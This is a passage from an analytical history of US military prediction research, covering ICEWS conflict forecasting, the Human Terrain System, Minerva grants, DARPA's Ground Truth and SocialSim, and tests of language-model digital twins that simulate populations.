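Such percentages are comparable only if people and models answer the same questions. Tournament organizers tend to ask questions whose answers are in doubt, so being right on 80% of them is impressive, whereas a model that is right on 80% of all country-months does worse than one that always predicts peace. The Good Judgment Project took a step toward a fair comparison in 2013, when it asked its forecasters two questions drawn from ICEWS. Predictive Heuristics reported that the questions were whether an insurgency would begin in Chad, and whether one would begin in Mozambique, between October 2013 and March 2014. Both concerned onsets, where the models were weakest. Two questions are too few to rank anyone, but several hundred of the same kind would have shown whether the models added anything to human judgment.

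### What became of ICEWS

DARPA's part of the work ended with a transfer to the military. The Office of Naval Research funded the worldwide version through 2013, and Lockheed Martin moved parts of the system into a planning network at US Strategic Command. AFCEA describes ICEWS as a program of record, meaning it had a regular place in the Pentagon's budget, and says it had about 100 models covering 177 countries. Its event data for 1996 to 2014 became public, and academics used it widely. *ICEWS Events of Interest Ground Truth Data Set*, by Lustick, O'Brien and colleagues, records which crises actually occurred, but it now carries the notice "THIS IS NO LONGER SUPPORTED". Without an up-to-date record, outsiders cannot score new forecasts of the five types of crisis.

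Lockheed Martin's models met the benchmarks for accuracy, precision and recall that DARPA had set in advance. Few programs in this history faced such a test. But a model can meet such benchmarks by recognizing crises already under way, so a funder that wants early warning needs a separate benchmark for predicting new crises.

It is also unclear how much the forecasts influenced decisions. *Uncomfortable Ground Truths* (Brookings, 2020) quotes an expert on prediction systems who says that modelers hand their models to the government ("throw them over the wall") and know of no specific cases in which one changed policy. If so, nobody can say whether a false alarm did harm or a correct warning did good. Critics doubted ICEWS's accuracy, but it caused far less outcry than Camelot or TIA. It relied largely on published news and made forecasts about countries, so no individual could discover that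 it had singled them out.

### Conflict forecasting and language models in 2025–26

New conflicts remain hard to predict, and in 2025 Chadefaux and Schincariol still found simple extrapolation hard to beat. The best sign of progress is that Mueller and Rauh used newspaper text to improve forecasts of new conflicts in countries long at peace. Their result suggests that news reports contain warnings that a country's conflict history does not.

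Language models could make better use of that text. JABARI reduced each story to an actor, an action and a target, while a language model can also use rumors, quotations and the background to a dispute. It can forecast directly from the articles and give reasons that an analyst can check. The failures of the 2013 models are therefore weak evidence of how well current AI can forecast.

A language model's forecasts show skill only if they beat simple baselines. In the 2026 test on escalation in Sudan and four other countries, escalation occurred in 21% of cases, so always predicting "no escalation" would be 79% accurate, and giving every case a 21% chance would produce a Brier score of 0.17.

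Another risk of testing on past events is that a language model's training data may include the outcomes. The model could then reproduce the answer without forecasting it, and instructing it to ignore that information does not guarantee that it will. The safest test is to ask about events that have not happened yet, as the Good Judgment Project did with Chad and Mozambique. Evaluators could use the same questions to compare language models with human forecasters and a simple rule that always predicts no change, and report the scores for onsets separately.

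## The Human Terrain System and the Minerva research grants

While DARPA's contractors forecast unrest from news reports, the Army sent social scientists to Iraq and Afghanistan to question people in person. Its Human Terrain System (HTS) placed small research teams with combat brigades from 2007 to 2014. The Pentagon's Minerva Research Initiative, begun in 2008, paid university scholars for unclassified studies of foreign societies. Both programs revived the Project Camelot argument about what social scientists may do for an army. HTS also exposed a gap in human-subjects review, in which an independent board checks that research on people is ethical and that participants consent.

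### What the teams did

HTS began as a response to roadside bombs. In *The Human Terrain System*, a 2015 book based on more than 20 interviews with staff and others, Sims argues that the Army turned to social scientists because it knew too little about the networks of people behind the bombs. According to a Human Terrain System (2011) briefing, the Pentagon's organization for defeating such bombs paid for a trial of five teams. The first joined a brigade of about 3,000 soldiers in Khost, Afghanistan, in February 2007. US Central Command asked for many more teams that year, so the program expanded before anyone could learn much from the trial.

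*Human Terrain at the Crossroads* (Price, 2017) describes teams of five to nine people, usually led by a serving or retired officer. One or two academic social scientists designed the research, several analysts gathered information in the field, and one or two managers handled the data and its classification.

The questions depended on what the brigade wanted to know. In Paktika province in late 2007, one team interviewed Afghans about tribal relations, local markets, the effects of military operations and their views of the government. Commanders often wanted answers within days or hours, far faster than ordinary fieldwork allows.

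The teams also predicted for commanders how people would respond to a planned operation. Steve Fondacaro, the retired colonel who managed HTS, gave an example from Iraq in ASIS International's *Anthropology and the Army*. Bomb attacks had increased in the north of one area before a provincial election. The team found that Sunnis there felt shut out because most polling stations were in the Shia south, and suggested free buses. The provincial government paid for them, and the election passed without violence. The advice was sensible, but one peaceful election is not enough evidence that the buses prevented an attack.

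The program had its own software for storing what people said. Defense Update's *Information Systems Help Warfighters Grasp the Human Terrain* describes a design that used the Army's system for patrol reports and services derived from its main intelligence database. Price writes that the software was cumbersome and failed to connect with that database. Intelligence officers could still get the answers, because the teams reported to the brigade's staff and many worked inside its intelligence section.

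Robert Albro, an anthropologist who studied HTS for the American Anthropological Association, feared that researchers would lose control of their data once it reached the military's secret network. Almost all the teams' reports were restricted to official use, and many were secret. Soldiers and analysts could read them, but outside scholars and local officials usually could not.

### Growth, cost and deaths

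HTS grew to 31 teams and, at its peak in 2010, more than 500 staff. Its annual budget rose from $20.4 million in 2006 to about $150 million by 2011. The anthropologist Roberto González, a longtime critic, puts total spending at more than $725 million in CounterPunch's *The Rise and Fall of the Human Terrain System*, which is compatible with Price's figure of "as much as $800 million".

Supporters and critics agree that the hiring was poor. González writes that most of the academics had no substantive knowledge of Iraqi or Afghan culture, and that very few spoke a local language. Ryan Evans served on a team in Helmand and remains proud of its work. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Seven Deadly Sins of the Human Terrain System*, he recalls that his job interview was two ten-minute phone calls.

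Training did not make up for this. Sims found that recruits bound for Helmand learned Dari, although people there speak Pashto. Another social scientist spent four months studying a Shia community near Baghdad, then learned as she boarded the plane that she was going to a Sunni area.

In 2009 an agreement with Iraq barred American contractors, so HTS had to turn its staff into government employees. CNA, a research organization that assessed HTS for Congress, estimated that the program lost 30% of its team members in the transition. The program's managers reported that 89% had become government employees. Sims suggests that the managers began counting in April, when many people had already left.

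Accounts also differ on how many team members died. González names three employees killed between May 2008 and January 2009: Michael Bhatia, Nicole Suveges and Paula Loyd. Inside Higher Ed reported in 2015 that four social scientists had died, but did not name them. A later death might explain the difference. Neither count includes any Iraqis or Afghans who were harmed because they had spoken to a team. The anthropologists who opposed HTS worried most about these people. One team member faced a murder charge for shooting an Afghan man in revenge for an attack on a colleague.

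### The anthropologists' objections

On October 31, 2007, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association (2007) declared its disapproval of HTS. The board relied on public information and its advisers' comments because its commission on military work had not yet examined HTS systematically. A few days later, in the association's *Final Report* (2007), the commission declined to oppose all work with the military and advised anthropologists to judge each role separately, so the board's objections were to HTS in particular.

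One objection was that people in a war zone may not feel free to refuse an interview, so their consent means little. Montgomery McFate, the anthropologist who helped found HTS, told Sims that researchers could explain who they were, ask permission and keep names out of their reports. But asking permission does not help someone who is afraid to say no. Edward Liebow, the association's director, thought people could not consent freely with armed soldiers around them. Some Afghans did speak their minds to armed men. Ryan Evans was with a British patrol when a man shouted at the soldiers for telling farmers to grow wheat and then walking through it. But someone willing to complain to a patrol may still not feel free to turn it away.

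The board also argued that researchers might be unable to distinguish themselves from soldiers. McFate answered that they could introduce themselves. But Ryan Evans carried a pistol on most of his missions, so an Afghan who heard that he was a researcher would still have seen an armed man arrive with a patrol.

Anthropologists have a duty not to harm the people they study, and the board warned that this could conflict with a team member's duty to the brigade. Adam Silverman, who served in Iraq, replied that he used his position to represent the population and always promoted nonlethal options. He and his teammates also saved an archaeological site from development. But the conflict divided recruits. In one training session, they debated whether to pass on information that could save American lives but would endanger its source. Some said they would not tell a unit where a bomb was, which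 horrified others.

The most serious charge was that commanders could use the teams' information to choose targets. Fondacaro said the teams had no training in targeting and that their job was to treat the "disease" of insurgency, not its symptoms, a metaphor Camelot's planners had also used. He complained to Sims that the critics wanted proof that nobody could ever use HTS work to target a person, a standard most major works of anthropology would fail. He was right that any published study of a village can be misused, but a team's report was more dangerous because it described people living in a brigade's area and went straight to the officers who planned operations there.

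Evidence from inside the program gives the charge some support. Jennifer Clark, an anthropologist who later helped run its social science work, recalled a training exercise in which the mock commander mostly wanted information for the use of force. Her teammates tried to gather material that would help with targeting, and only she objected. González cites a report that an employee supported interrogations in Afghanistan. None of these accounts documents a raid or air strike that resulted from a team's interviews, but the secrecy of the reports would make such a case hard to find.

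The board's last concern was that HTS could endanger anthropologists with no connection to it, and the people they studied, if people abroad came to associate the discipline with American military operations. After Camelot, Chilean pollsters had already found that a scandal over military research could make people refuse to answer their questions.

The commission then investigated HTS, interviewing dozens of current and former participants. Its 2009 report concluded that work done for military missions, without outside review and in a potentially coercive setting, "can no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology". Davies (2016), in *Institutional Failure*, dismisses the report as biased and short of primary evidence. His criticism is somewhat persuasive on targeting, where the critics mostly described risks, but less so on consent and identification, because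 those problems resulted from sending researchers out on armed patrols.

The association could not stop the program. More than 1,000 anthropologists pledged to stay out of counterinsurgency work, and Sims believes the criticism kept the best-qualified anthropologists from applying. HTS hired political scientists, geographers, archaeologists and theologians instead.

### What the evaluations measured

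After press reports of mismanagement and the deaths of three contractors, the House Armed Services Committee ordered the CNA assessment, which appeared in 2010. Researchers at West Point, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) and the National Defense University (NDU) also studied the teams. The table draws on descriptions by Sims and Davies.

| Study | Evidence | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| West Point, 2008 | Interviews with commanders in Iraq, including some without teams | Covered only the early period |
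| CNA, 2010 | Assessment ordered by Congress | Little time with the program and little cooperation from the Army; combined results from different countries |
| IDA | A very large set of interviews | Combined results from different countries |
| NDU, 2013 | Commanders' views from the other three studies, plus new interviews | Covered only early teams in Afghanistan; no direct access to the program |

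Davies, a co-author of the NDU study, reports that the overwhelming majority of commanders found their teams useful and that many wanted more teams. According to Price, commanders said the teams had helped them use less force, plan better projects and deal more successfully with local leaders. Some commanders disagreed, including one brigade commander who told an Army investigator that his team was "incapable and of little value" and that its surveys made Iraqis anxious. Team members judged their own work more harshly than commanders did.

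The four favorable studies that defenders often cite are not independent, because the NDU researchers reused the interviews from the other three. The NDU study also concluded that the teams "collectively were unable to make a major contribution to the counterinsurgency effort". Davies insists that this was a criticism of the Pentagon and the Army in general. Either way, the conclusion is consistent with the commanders' praise, because a team could help its commander without having much effect on the war as a whole.

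None of this shows whether the teams reduced violence. Commanders could say whether a briefing was clear and whether they acted on it, but they could not know what would have happened without it. They might also have hesitated to criticize a program that General David Petraeus, the leading advocate of counterinsurgency, strongly supported. West Point's interviews with commanders who had no team helped, but they compared only officers' opinions. A better test would have compared attacks and civilian deaths in similar districts with and without teams, ideally after assigning the first teams to brigades at random.

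The evaluators could also have recorded the teams' predictions about local reactions and checked them later, as the Duke researchers did with their forecasts of conflict. They could have asked the villagers who answered the questions whether they had felt free to refuse.

### Research, intelligence and the review boards

The Pentagon follows the same basic rule on human subjects as other federal agencies. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to produce generalizable knowledge, which applies beyond the case at hand. The Army's Human Research Protections Office told Sims that Pentagon-supported research on people needs a review board's approval if it involves more than minimal risk. Interviews and surveys can be exempt, for instance if no one could identify the respondents from the records.

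Information that a unit gathers for its own operations can fall outside the rule. A scholar who asks 50 shopkeepers whether insurgents tax them, in order to write about how rebellions raise money, is doing research, but if an officer asks the same questions to plan next month's patrols, that is an operational activity and no board has to review it. The shopkeepers run at least as much risk when the officer asks. A revision of the federal rule published in 2017, after HTS had closed, made this explicit by stating that authorized operational activities in support of intelligence and defense missions are not research.

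HTS managers used both arguments for avoiding board review. McFate believed that the teams' interviews qualified for the exemption, and said that stopping for a board's approval in the middle of a war was "simply not feasible". Clark later argued that most of the work was not research, apart from surveys run by the headquarters for each country. In 2007 the managers asked Army lawyers for a letter confirming that HTS was exempt. They repeated the request every quarter for two years before they got the letter, and the teams kept interviewing people in the meantime.

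In 2010 the protections office made its own inquiries and agreed that the program was exempt. But Congress had suspended HTS's funding and the managers needed to satisfy their critics, so they accepted a lighter check. Teams submitted each research proposal with a questionnaire that took about two minutes. Even this form slowed work that commanders wanted within hours.

The exemption from ethics review for anonymous interviews was poorly suited to war. It depended on what a researcher wrote down, but in a small village neighbors could see whom the patrol had visited. Full review would not have dealt with targeting either, because under the federal rule boards should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks.

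HTS leaders told anthropologists that the program did not do intelligence work. That denial would have made HTS look more like research, yet the leaders also kept it away from the boards that review research. An anthropologist familiar with HTS described "a fair amount of shenanigans" to avoid those boards. By 2011 the managers were openly calling HTS an intelligence asset. Ryan Evans thinks they should have done so from the start, since the teams collected and analyzed information to guide military operations. That would have been more honest, but it would also have weakened the case for any outside review of how the teams treated people.

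### How the program ended

HTS closed on September 30, 2014. The Army said commanders in Afghanistan no longer needed the teams, and Davies agrees. González also points to scandals over false time sheets and sexual harassment, and to Representative Duncan Hunter's campaign against the program. The timing favors the Army's account, since the worst management problems dated from before 2010 and the teams left when the brigades did. The program might still have survived if another part of the military had been willing to pay for it. War funds had covered most of the teams' cost, and no command took over that cost when the funds ran out. Congress authorized a small pilot for US Pacific Command, but nobody funded it. The Army kept a small research office in the United States, the Global Cultural Knowledge Network, which sends no one into the field.

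### Minerva

Secretary of Defense Robert Gates launched Minerva in 2008, urging the Pentagon to "again embrace eggheads and ideas". Because its grants supported university research, they fell under the human-subjects rules that HTS had largely avoided.

Critics of Minerva objected mainly to the Pentagon choosing which studies to fund. In 2008 the American Anthropological Association asked the government to send the money through civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation, which had long experience with peer review. The Pentagon ran one competition jointly with the foundation but kept control of the main program. The armed services issued the grants, and their program managers oversaw the projects.

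Civilian reviewers would probably have picked sounder studies, but they could only have chosen among proposals on topics the Pentagon had announced. They could not have removed the deeper worry that Pentagon money was shaping what social scientists chose to study. Redden (2020) reported in *Pentagon Proposes Cuts to Social Science Research* that this worry persisted twelve years later. Other critics thought Minerva too academic. CSBA, a defense think tank in Washington, complained in an analysis that the Pentagon's own social scientists had captured the program and that it was becoming irrelevant.

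The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Minerva Research Initiative* (2020) found that Minerva's goals still appealed to both security officials and scholars, but it could not reach credible conclusions about the program's effects because the committee could not collect the necessary data. One possible approach would have been to compare the later work and military contacts of applicants who narrowly won a grant with those of applicants who narrowly missed one.

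The first Trump administration proposed ending Minerva in its 2020 budget. WGBH's *As the War on Terror Winds Down, the Pentagon Cuts Social Science* (2020) reports that critics thought the program had never quite achieved its aims, while supporters noted that it cost a small fraction of the price of a new missile. It survived for another five years. On March 7, 2025, the Pentagon announced that it was scrapping its whole social science portfolio, saying it wanted to save money and invest in battlefield technology. The Department of Defense's *Pentagon Culls Social Science Research* (2025) puts the first-year savings from ending 91 studies at more than $30 million, about a fifth of HTS's annual cost at its height.

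The cuts included all of Minerva. According to Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Shutters Research Programs*, the program's website, which held reports on finished and current projects, went offline. Nicholas Evans (2025), who lost three Pentagon-funded research projects, including one on AI policy, called Minerva one of the first casualties of the government's attacks on science.

Minerva appears to have no direct successor. The Pentagon still funds university research, and in October 2026 it announced $150 million for 20 teams (Newsroom America, *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams*, 2026). But that money comes from a general science program that dates from 1985, and the achievements the Pentagon cites for it are in fuel cells, X-ray imaging and new materials.

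## Simulated societies, from DARPA's tests to language models

When a population model fails in a real country, it is hard to tell whether the society was too complicated or the researchers' methods were poor. Two DARPA programs tried to test the methods. In Ground Truth, researchers studied artificial societies whose rules the testers knew. In SocialSim, they simulated how information spreads online and compared the results with real posts. Researchers have since turned to simulated populations of language-model agents, each answering as a particular person or type of person. These agents can roughly estimate average opinion in well-documented countries, but they predict individuals' answers poorly. They also do worse on some populations that appear rarely in their training data, such as Myanmar's.

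### Ground Truth: societies with known rules

Researchers can rarely check a theory about the causes of unrest, because nobody has a list of the true causes. Naugle, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *The Ground Truth program*, describe how DARPA got around this by using societies that existed only inside computers. Four teams each built a virtual world of agents, simulated people who follow programmed rules. In one world, 10,000 agents commuted, ate and slept. Another had regional elections and groups competing for income, and a third put families in the path of a hurricane. Experienced intelligence analysts helped design the fourth, a state with an insurgency, food shortages and popular unrest, according to Graziul, Belikov and colleagues (2022), in *Does big data serve policy?*

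Graziul's team at the University of Chicago was one of two that studied all four worlds. The other was at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Neither could talk to the people who had built the worlds. They sent requests for surveys, observations or experiments to a test team, which passed them on and returned the data. There were three rounds, and in each the researchers took three tests on every world:

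- To explain a world, they drew a diagram of its causes, with an arrow wherever one variable affected another, such as from an agent's age to the places the agent visited.
- To predict, they answered questions about the world's future, including what would happen if something changed.
- To prescribe, they proposed actions to reach a goal, such as reducing disease or casualties. The builders then ran the simulation with those actions and measured the result.

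The prescribe test is impossible in real life, where nobody can run the same country twice, once with a policy and once without it.

Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues published the scores in *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (2022). The table gives the third-round scores, with Chicago's first and Johns Hopkins's second.

| World | True causal links found | Proposed links that were true | Acceptable predictions | Acceptable prescriptions |
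|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban life | 17% / 15% | 19% / 26% | 32% / 28% | 100% / 100% |
| Financial governance | 15% / 15% | 34% / 28% | 50% / 75% | 33% / 83% |
| Disaster response | 7% / 16% | 13% / 18% | 44% / 31% | 83% / 66% |
| Geopolitical conflict | 11% / 13% | 2% / 9% | – | – |

The conflict world has no scores for prediction or prescription because the simulation had a fault. This world was the one most like the problems that interest the Pentagon. In this round, at least 90% of the causal links the researchers proposed for it were false.

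About 27% of predictions and 65% of prescriptions were acceptable, averaged over both teams, all three rounds and the other three worlds. Prescriptions may have done better because steering a society can require finding only one action with a strong effect, while a forecast depends on everything that affects the outcome. Some prescriptions may also have been easier to get right. The testers sometimes counted how many actions moved an outcome in the desired direction, and a coin toss would pick the right direction about half the time. The published results do not include scores for random guessing or a simple rule, so it is unclear how much of the 65% was due to skill.

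In the first round, the organizers limited the data to what a researcher might realistically collect. The teams found this so frustrating that the organizers relaxed the limits, and in the third round they gave the teams complete datasets for the predict and prescribe tests. Yet Naugle and colleagues found no evidence that the amount of data affected performance. They also expected that teams that better understood cause and effect in a simulated world would predict it better, but this understanding by itself explained only 1% of the variation in prediction scores. The teams said they had largely ignored their causal diagrams when making predictions. Neither result is strong, because there were few teams and the worlds, questions and data all changed between rounds.

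Graziul's team blamed some of its errors on its own expertise. Its analysts assumed that variables with familiar labels worked as they would in real life, and this assumption was often wrong. They also overlooked features, such as hunger, that seemed too basic to ask about. Graziul and colleagues add that academic journals reward the discovery of new causes, while a policymaker usually needs to know the most important ones. The team did better when several groups worked on the same problem with different methods.

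Naugle and colleagues concluded that artificial worlds are useful for testing research methods, and that today's methods are only modestly good at finding causes, forecasting outcomes or recommending what to do. The program did not test whether a method that works in an artificial world also works in a real one. Real societies are presumably more complex, but researchers also know far more about them than the teams knew about these worlds. A commander therefore cannot use the scores to judge how far to trust a model of a real country.

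### SocialSim: forecasting what people post

SocialSim dealt with real people's online accounts. According to DARPA's *SocialSim*, the government was relying on small teams of experts to "speculate how information may spread online", and nobody knew how accurate their predictions were. DARPA wanted simulations that would help analyze adversaries' disinformation and get information to people after disasters, and that might support other missions. The program's full title referred to "evaluating online messaging campaigns".

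*Computational Simulation of Online Social Behavior (SocialSim)* (Pfautz, 2017), a briefing for potential contractors, describes a program planned to last four years and cost about $42 million. Users could run the simulations for training, wargames and forecasts, and to help them choose the best course of action "without the potential consequences of operating in the real world". Pfautz, who managed the program, ruled out any proposal to target specific individuals. Both an independent board and Pentagon headquarters would review research on human subjects, a stricter check than the Human Terrain System faced.

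In each test, teams received a record of past activity and simulated what would come next, and evaluators compared the simulation with what happened. In one early test, teams used 30 months of records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to simulate the following month. *Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem* (2019) reports that simulating only a sample of users, even hundreds of thousands, gave inconsistent and often misleading results, so the team simulated the whole population. One kind of agent succeeded partly because GitHub users change their behavior slowly. An agent that repeats what its user did last month will usually be right, much as a conflict model usually is when it predicts that wars will continue.

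Later tests covered political discussions on sites such as Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. The simplest baseline, which replayed the last few weeks of activity as its forecast for the next few, was hard to beat. In discussions of Chinese investment in East Africa, one team's models beat this replay by 36% to 46% in predicting the total volume of activity, but by only 15% to 30% in predicting the pattern of who interacted with whom. Another version predicted that pattern less well than the replay on six of eight topics when it had to rely on its own forecasts of volume, but better on six of the eight when the researchers gave it the true volumes.

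Individual behavior was hard to simulate partly because so many users were new. In the same discussions, at least 60% of each day's active Twitter users and 90% of YouTube users had not appeared in the training data. A simulation can estimate how many newcomers will join a conversation, but it has no history from which to predict what any one of them will do.

The choice of score also mattered. A nearly flat forecast could have a smaller average error than one that included sudden bursts of posts, even though the system's users would mainly want warning of the bursts. Real-world events often caused these bursts, so the models needed news from outside the platform.

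*Simulating User-Level Twitter Activity with XGBoost and Probabilistic Hybrid Models* (2022), a DARPA-funded paper, suggests that governments could use forecasts of Twitter activity to understand public opinion about the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, a group of Chinese-backed building projects. An official can use a forecast of more tweets about new roads to learn what some Pakistanis will be discussing, but the forecast doesn't measure public opinion, because people who tweet are not a random sample of the public and some accounts may belong to organized campaigns.

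These tests also did not address the question in the program's title. They compared simulations with what people had posted, which measures how well a model forecasts ordinary activity but not what difference a message would make.

### How a language model stands in for a population

SocialSim's agents learned from records of what users had done, whereas a language model has learned from a vast amount of text and can answer as someone for whom no such records exist. The simplest method is to describe a type of person in the prompt. A researcher might tell the model to answer as a 45-year-old rural Pakistani woman with a primary education, then ask how much she trusts the army. The researcher can record the probability the model gives to each answer, repeat this for other types of people, and weight the results by each type's share of the population. Simulmatics combined its 480 voter types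 in much the same way, but it had real poll results for each type.

In another method, researchers interview real people or give them long questionnaires, then put each person's answers in the prompt and ask the model to respond as that person would. The result, often called a digital twin, can draw on the person's history and beliefs, not only on age, sex and education, but someone has to collect that information first.

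Researchers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on real survey answers or on choices people made in experiments. The best-known example is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues released in 2025. They fine-tuned Meta's open model, Llama, on Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiments. In many of these experiments, participants repeatedly chose between options with uncertain rewards.

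Critics, including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, object that such models lack the limits of a human mind. For instance, a language model can keep thousands of digits in its prompt, while a person forgets all but a few. A model may therefore match people's choices in familiar experiments without reaching them the way people do, and may mispredict them when the situation changes.

Two later tests partly support the critics. When researchers at Columbia University built digital twins on Centaur, it did worse than OpenAI's GPT-4.1, although they thought its older base model or their own formatting might be to blame. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models of different sizes on Psych-101 and concentrated on five experiments that had proved hard for models to imitate. The larger fine-tuned models did not reliably beat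 the smaller ones on four of the five, including studies of how people handle risk and how they apply what they have learned to a related task. Size did help on two easier experiments.

### What a score of 85% means

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews to build agents that simulated more than 1,000 people, and reported a normalized accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. They divided the agents' accuracy by the rate at which people repeated their own answers, because people often answer differently when asked the same question twice. If people repeat 80% of their answers and an agent matches 68%, its normalized accuracy is 68 ÷ 80, or 85%, although it got 32% of the answers wrong.

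The adjustment is reasonable, because an agent can hardly be expected to predict people's answers better than they can themselves. But the score looks more impressive than it is unless we compare it with the score of an agent that has no information about the individuals. Suppose 60% of people choose the most popular answer to each question. An agent that gives that answer for everyone matches 60% of answers, so its normalized accuracy is 75%. The interviews would then account for only ten of the 85 points.

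Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, raise two other doubts about the 2024 study. Its data are not public, and it is unclear how much the interviews overlapped with the survey. If a woman tells the interviewer that she opposes the death penalty, her agent can simply repeat that answer in the survey. A second project, Twin-2K-500, made its data public. It built twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. On held-back questions, the twins' average accuracy was 72% (88% when normalized), by a measure that gives partial credit for answers close to the person's own. The project did not compare the twins with agents that knew only a person's demographics.

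Park's study was an important early result, and *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) still describes interview-based agents as having the highest reported fidelity. Larger tests on new questions have since produced less positive results.

### The large test of digital twins

Peng's group at Columbia invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, misinformation and privacy. The researchers compared the answers of the 1,784 people who took part with those of their twins on 164 measures. They scored accuracy by the distance between the two answers. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the range and scores 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether the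 twins' answers predict who will answer higher or lower than others.

| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. This closed 32% of the gap between random and perfect answers, but a model that knew nothing about the person closed 28%, so hours' worth of personal information added only four percentage points. The 500 answers were barely more useful than 14 demographic facts. They helped to tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% of the variation among people.

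Park's team had reported a much higher correlation, but they compared each person's answers with the agent's across many questions. An agent can do well on that test just by giving the typical answer to each question, because almost everyone condemns theft and far fewer people condemn gambling. Peng and colleagues compared people on one question at a time. That is the relevant test for anyone who wants to know which members of a group would support a militia or believe a rumor.

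The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, or about half a point on a seven-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. That is about as accurate as polling eight to ten people at random. A random sample of 100 would typically be off by no more than 0.1 standard deviations. A simulated average is a poor substitute for a poll, but it may still be useful where no poll exists.

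Some of the errors were also systematic. Compared with their human counterparts, the twins were more trusting of other people, more willing to pay taxes for health care, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. Adding more twins would not remove a bias they all share.

**The spread of opinion.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 measures. This is a serious flaw for a military user, who may care most about a small minority with extreme views. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve and 2.3% of people are extreme enough to support an armed group. A simulation with the right average but a standard deviation 30% too small would put that share at about 0.2%. The further training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant tends to make its answers more uniform, so Ziems's team tested models without it.

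The twins gave stereotyped answers, closer to those of agents given only a person's demographics than to those of the person they were supposed to imitate. They were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes, or strong political views. Politics was among the subjects on which they were worst at telling people apart.

Predicting how an individual will change is harder still. Ziems's team gave models Americans' answers to earlier rounds of a survey that began in 1986 and asked them to predict the same people's answers in 2019. The best model was right 65% of the time. The team estimated that raising its accuracy by five percentage points without other improvements would take over 1,000 times as much computing power.

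For influence operations, the most important test of a simulation is whether it can predict how a message would change people's answers. Researchers can check this against experiments that randomly assign people to different messages. Ziems and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Luke Hewitt and others as evidence that language models can forecast average effects in many social science experiments. Peng's group accepts that models often get the direction of an effect right but notes that they tend to overestimate its size. The original Twin-2K-500 twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people.

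If a model exaggerates the effects of two messages equally, a planner might still be able to use it to rank them. But the exaggeration would be a serious problem for a planner deciding whether a campaign is worth running, or whether its benefits justify the risk of exposure. Survey experiments also measure what people say just after reading something, so even a perfect forecast of the results would not show whether people still held that view a month later or had acted on it.

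Newer models did not solve these problems in the Columbia tests. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their highest correlation, 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero. The models released during 2026 are more capable and may do better, but this needs testing, since greater general ability has not always made models better at imitating people.

### When the model already knows the experiment

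Leakage, in which a test's answers appear in the training data, can spoil a simulated experiment just as it can spoil a forecast of past events.

In the Columbia study, the twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with an option someone has selected for you in advance, in a classic experiment that textbooks and articles have described many times. They did not show it when the researchers tested it with a new experiment. The twins also failed to reproduce two well-known quirks of consumer choice, in which adding a third option changes which of the other two people prefer. They tended to behave like better-informed and more rational versions of the people they represented.

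Leakage is hard to rule out for any famous survey or experiment, including those that Park's team and Twin-2K-500 used. The best protection is to run new studies and collect the human answers oneself, as Peng's group did. This protection may not last, because the group has published its data so that others can test better twins, and future models may train on that data.

A second check is to change details that shouldn't matter. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* examines whether a finding from simulated agents holds when the set-up changes but the rules of the game stay the same. If rewording a question without changing its meaning changes which message wins, the result reflects the prompt more than the population.

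### Populations with little data

The Columbia twins imitated Americans, who have written or inspired a large share of the text on the internet. Militaries often want to know about people who account for less of that text. Ziems's team tested models on World Values Survey data from 17 countries and regions, including Pakistan, Myanmar, Libya and Nigeria. The team grouped people by country, sex, age, education, class, religiosity and whether they lived in a city.

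The team scored each model by how far its predicted spread of answers was from the real one, with zero a perfect match. The best average score was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, if the public split evenly on a yes-or-no question, a model that predicted a split of about 80 to 20 would score 0.23. One that predicted 89 to 11 would score 0.48, and errors of either size could make a divided country look united.

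General progress in AI also improved simulations of some populations much more than others. Across 35 models, scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning explained 60% of the variation in how well the models imitated Canadians. The figure was 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan, so those scores would give a buyer little help in choosing a model to simulate Pakistanis. To find out why, the researchers counted how often the names of each place's ten largest cities appeared in a sample of training text. The more often the names appeared, the more closely the models' success at imitating that population followed their general ability, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two rankings.

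In a separate set of 85 small models, however, errors fell steadily as computing power rose, and the team estimated that the error for Myanmar could approach zero with about 83 times as much computing power. This estimate looks optimistic because it assumes that each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same amount of error. Under the team's own scaling formula, each increase removes a fixed proportion of the remaining error, so about a third of the error would remain. All these results come from models of up to 70 billion parameters without the training that turns them into assistants, so they are only indirect evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

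Ziems and colleagues advise against using language models to simulate underrepresented populations, but expect that simulating people in places like Canada and China will soon be cheaper and more reliable than surveying them. The American results give some reason to doubt that expectation, because Americans are among the best-documented populations and their simulated twins still performed worse than a small poll.

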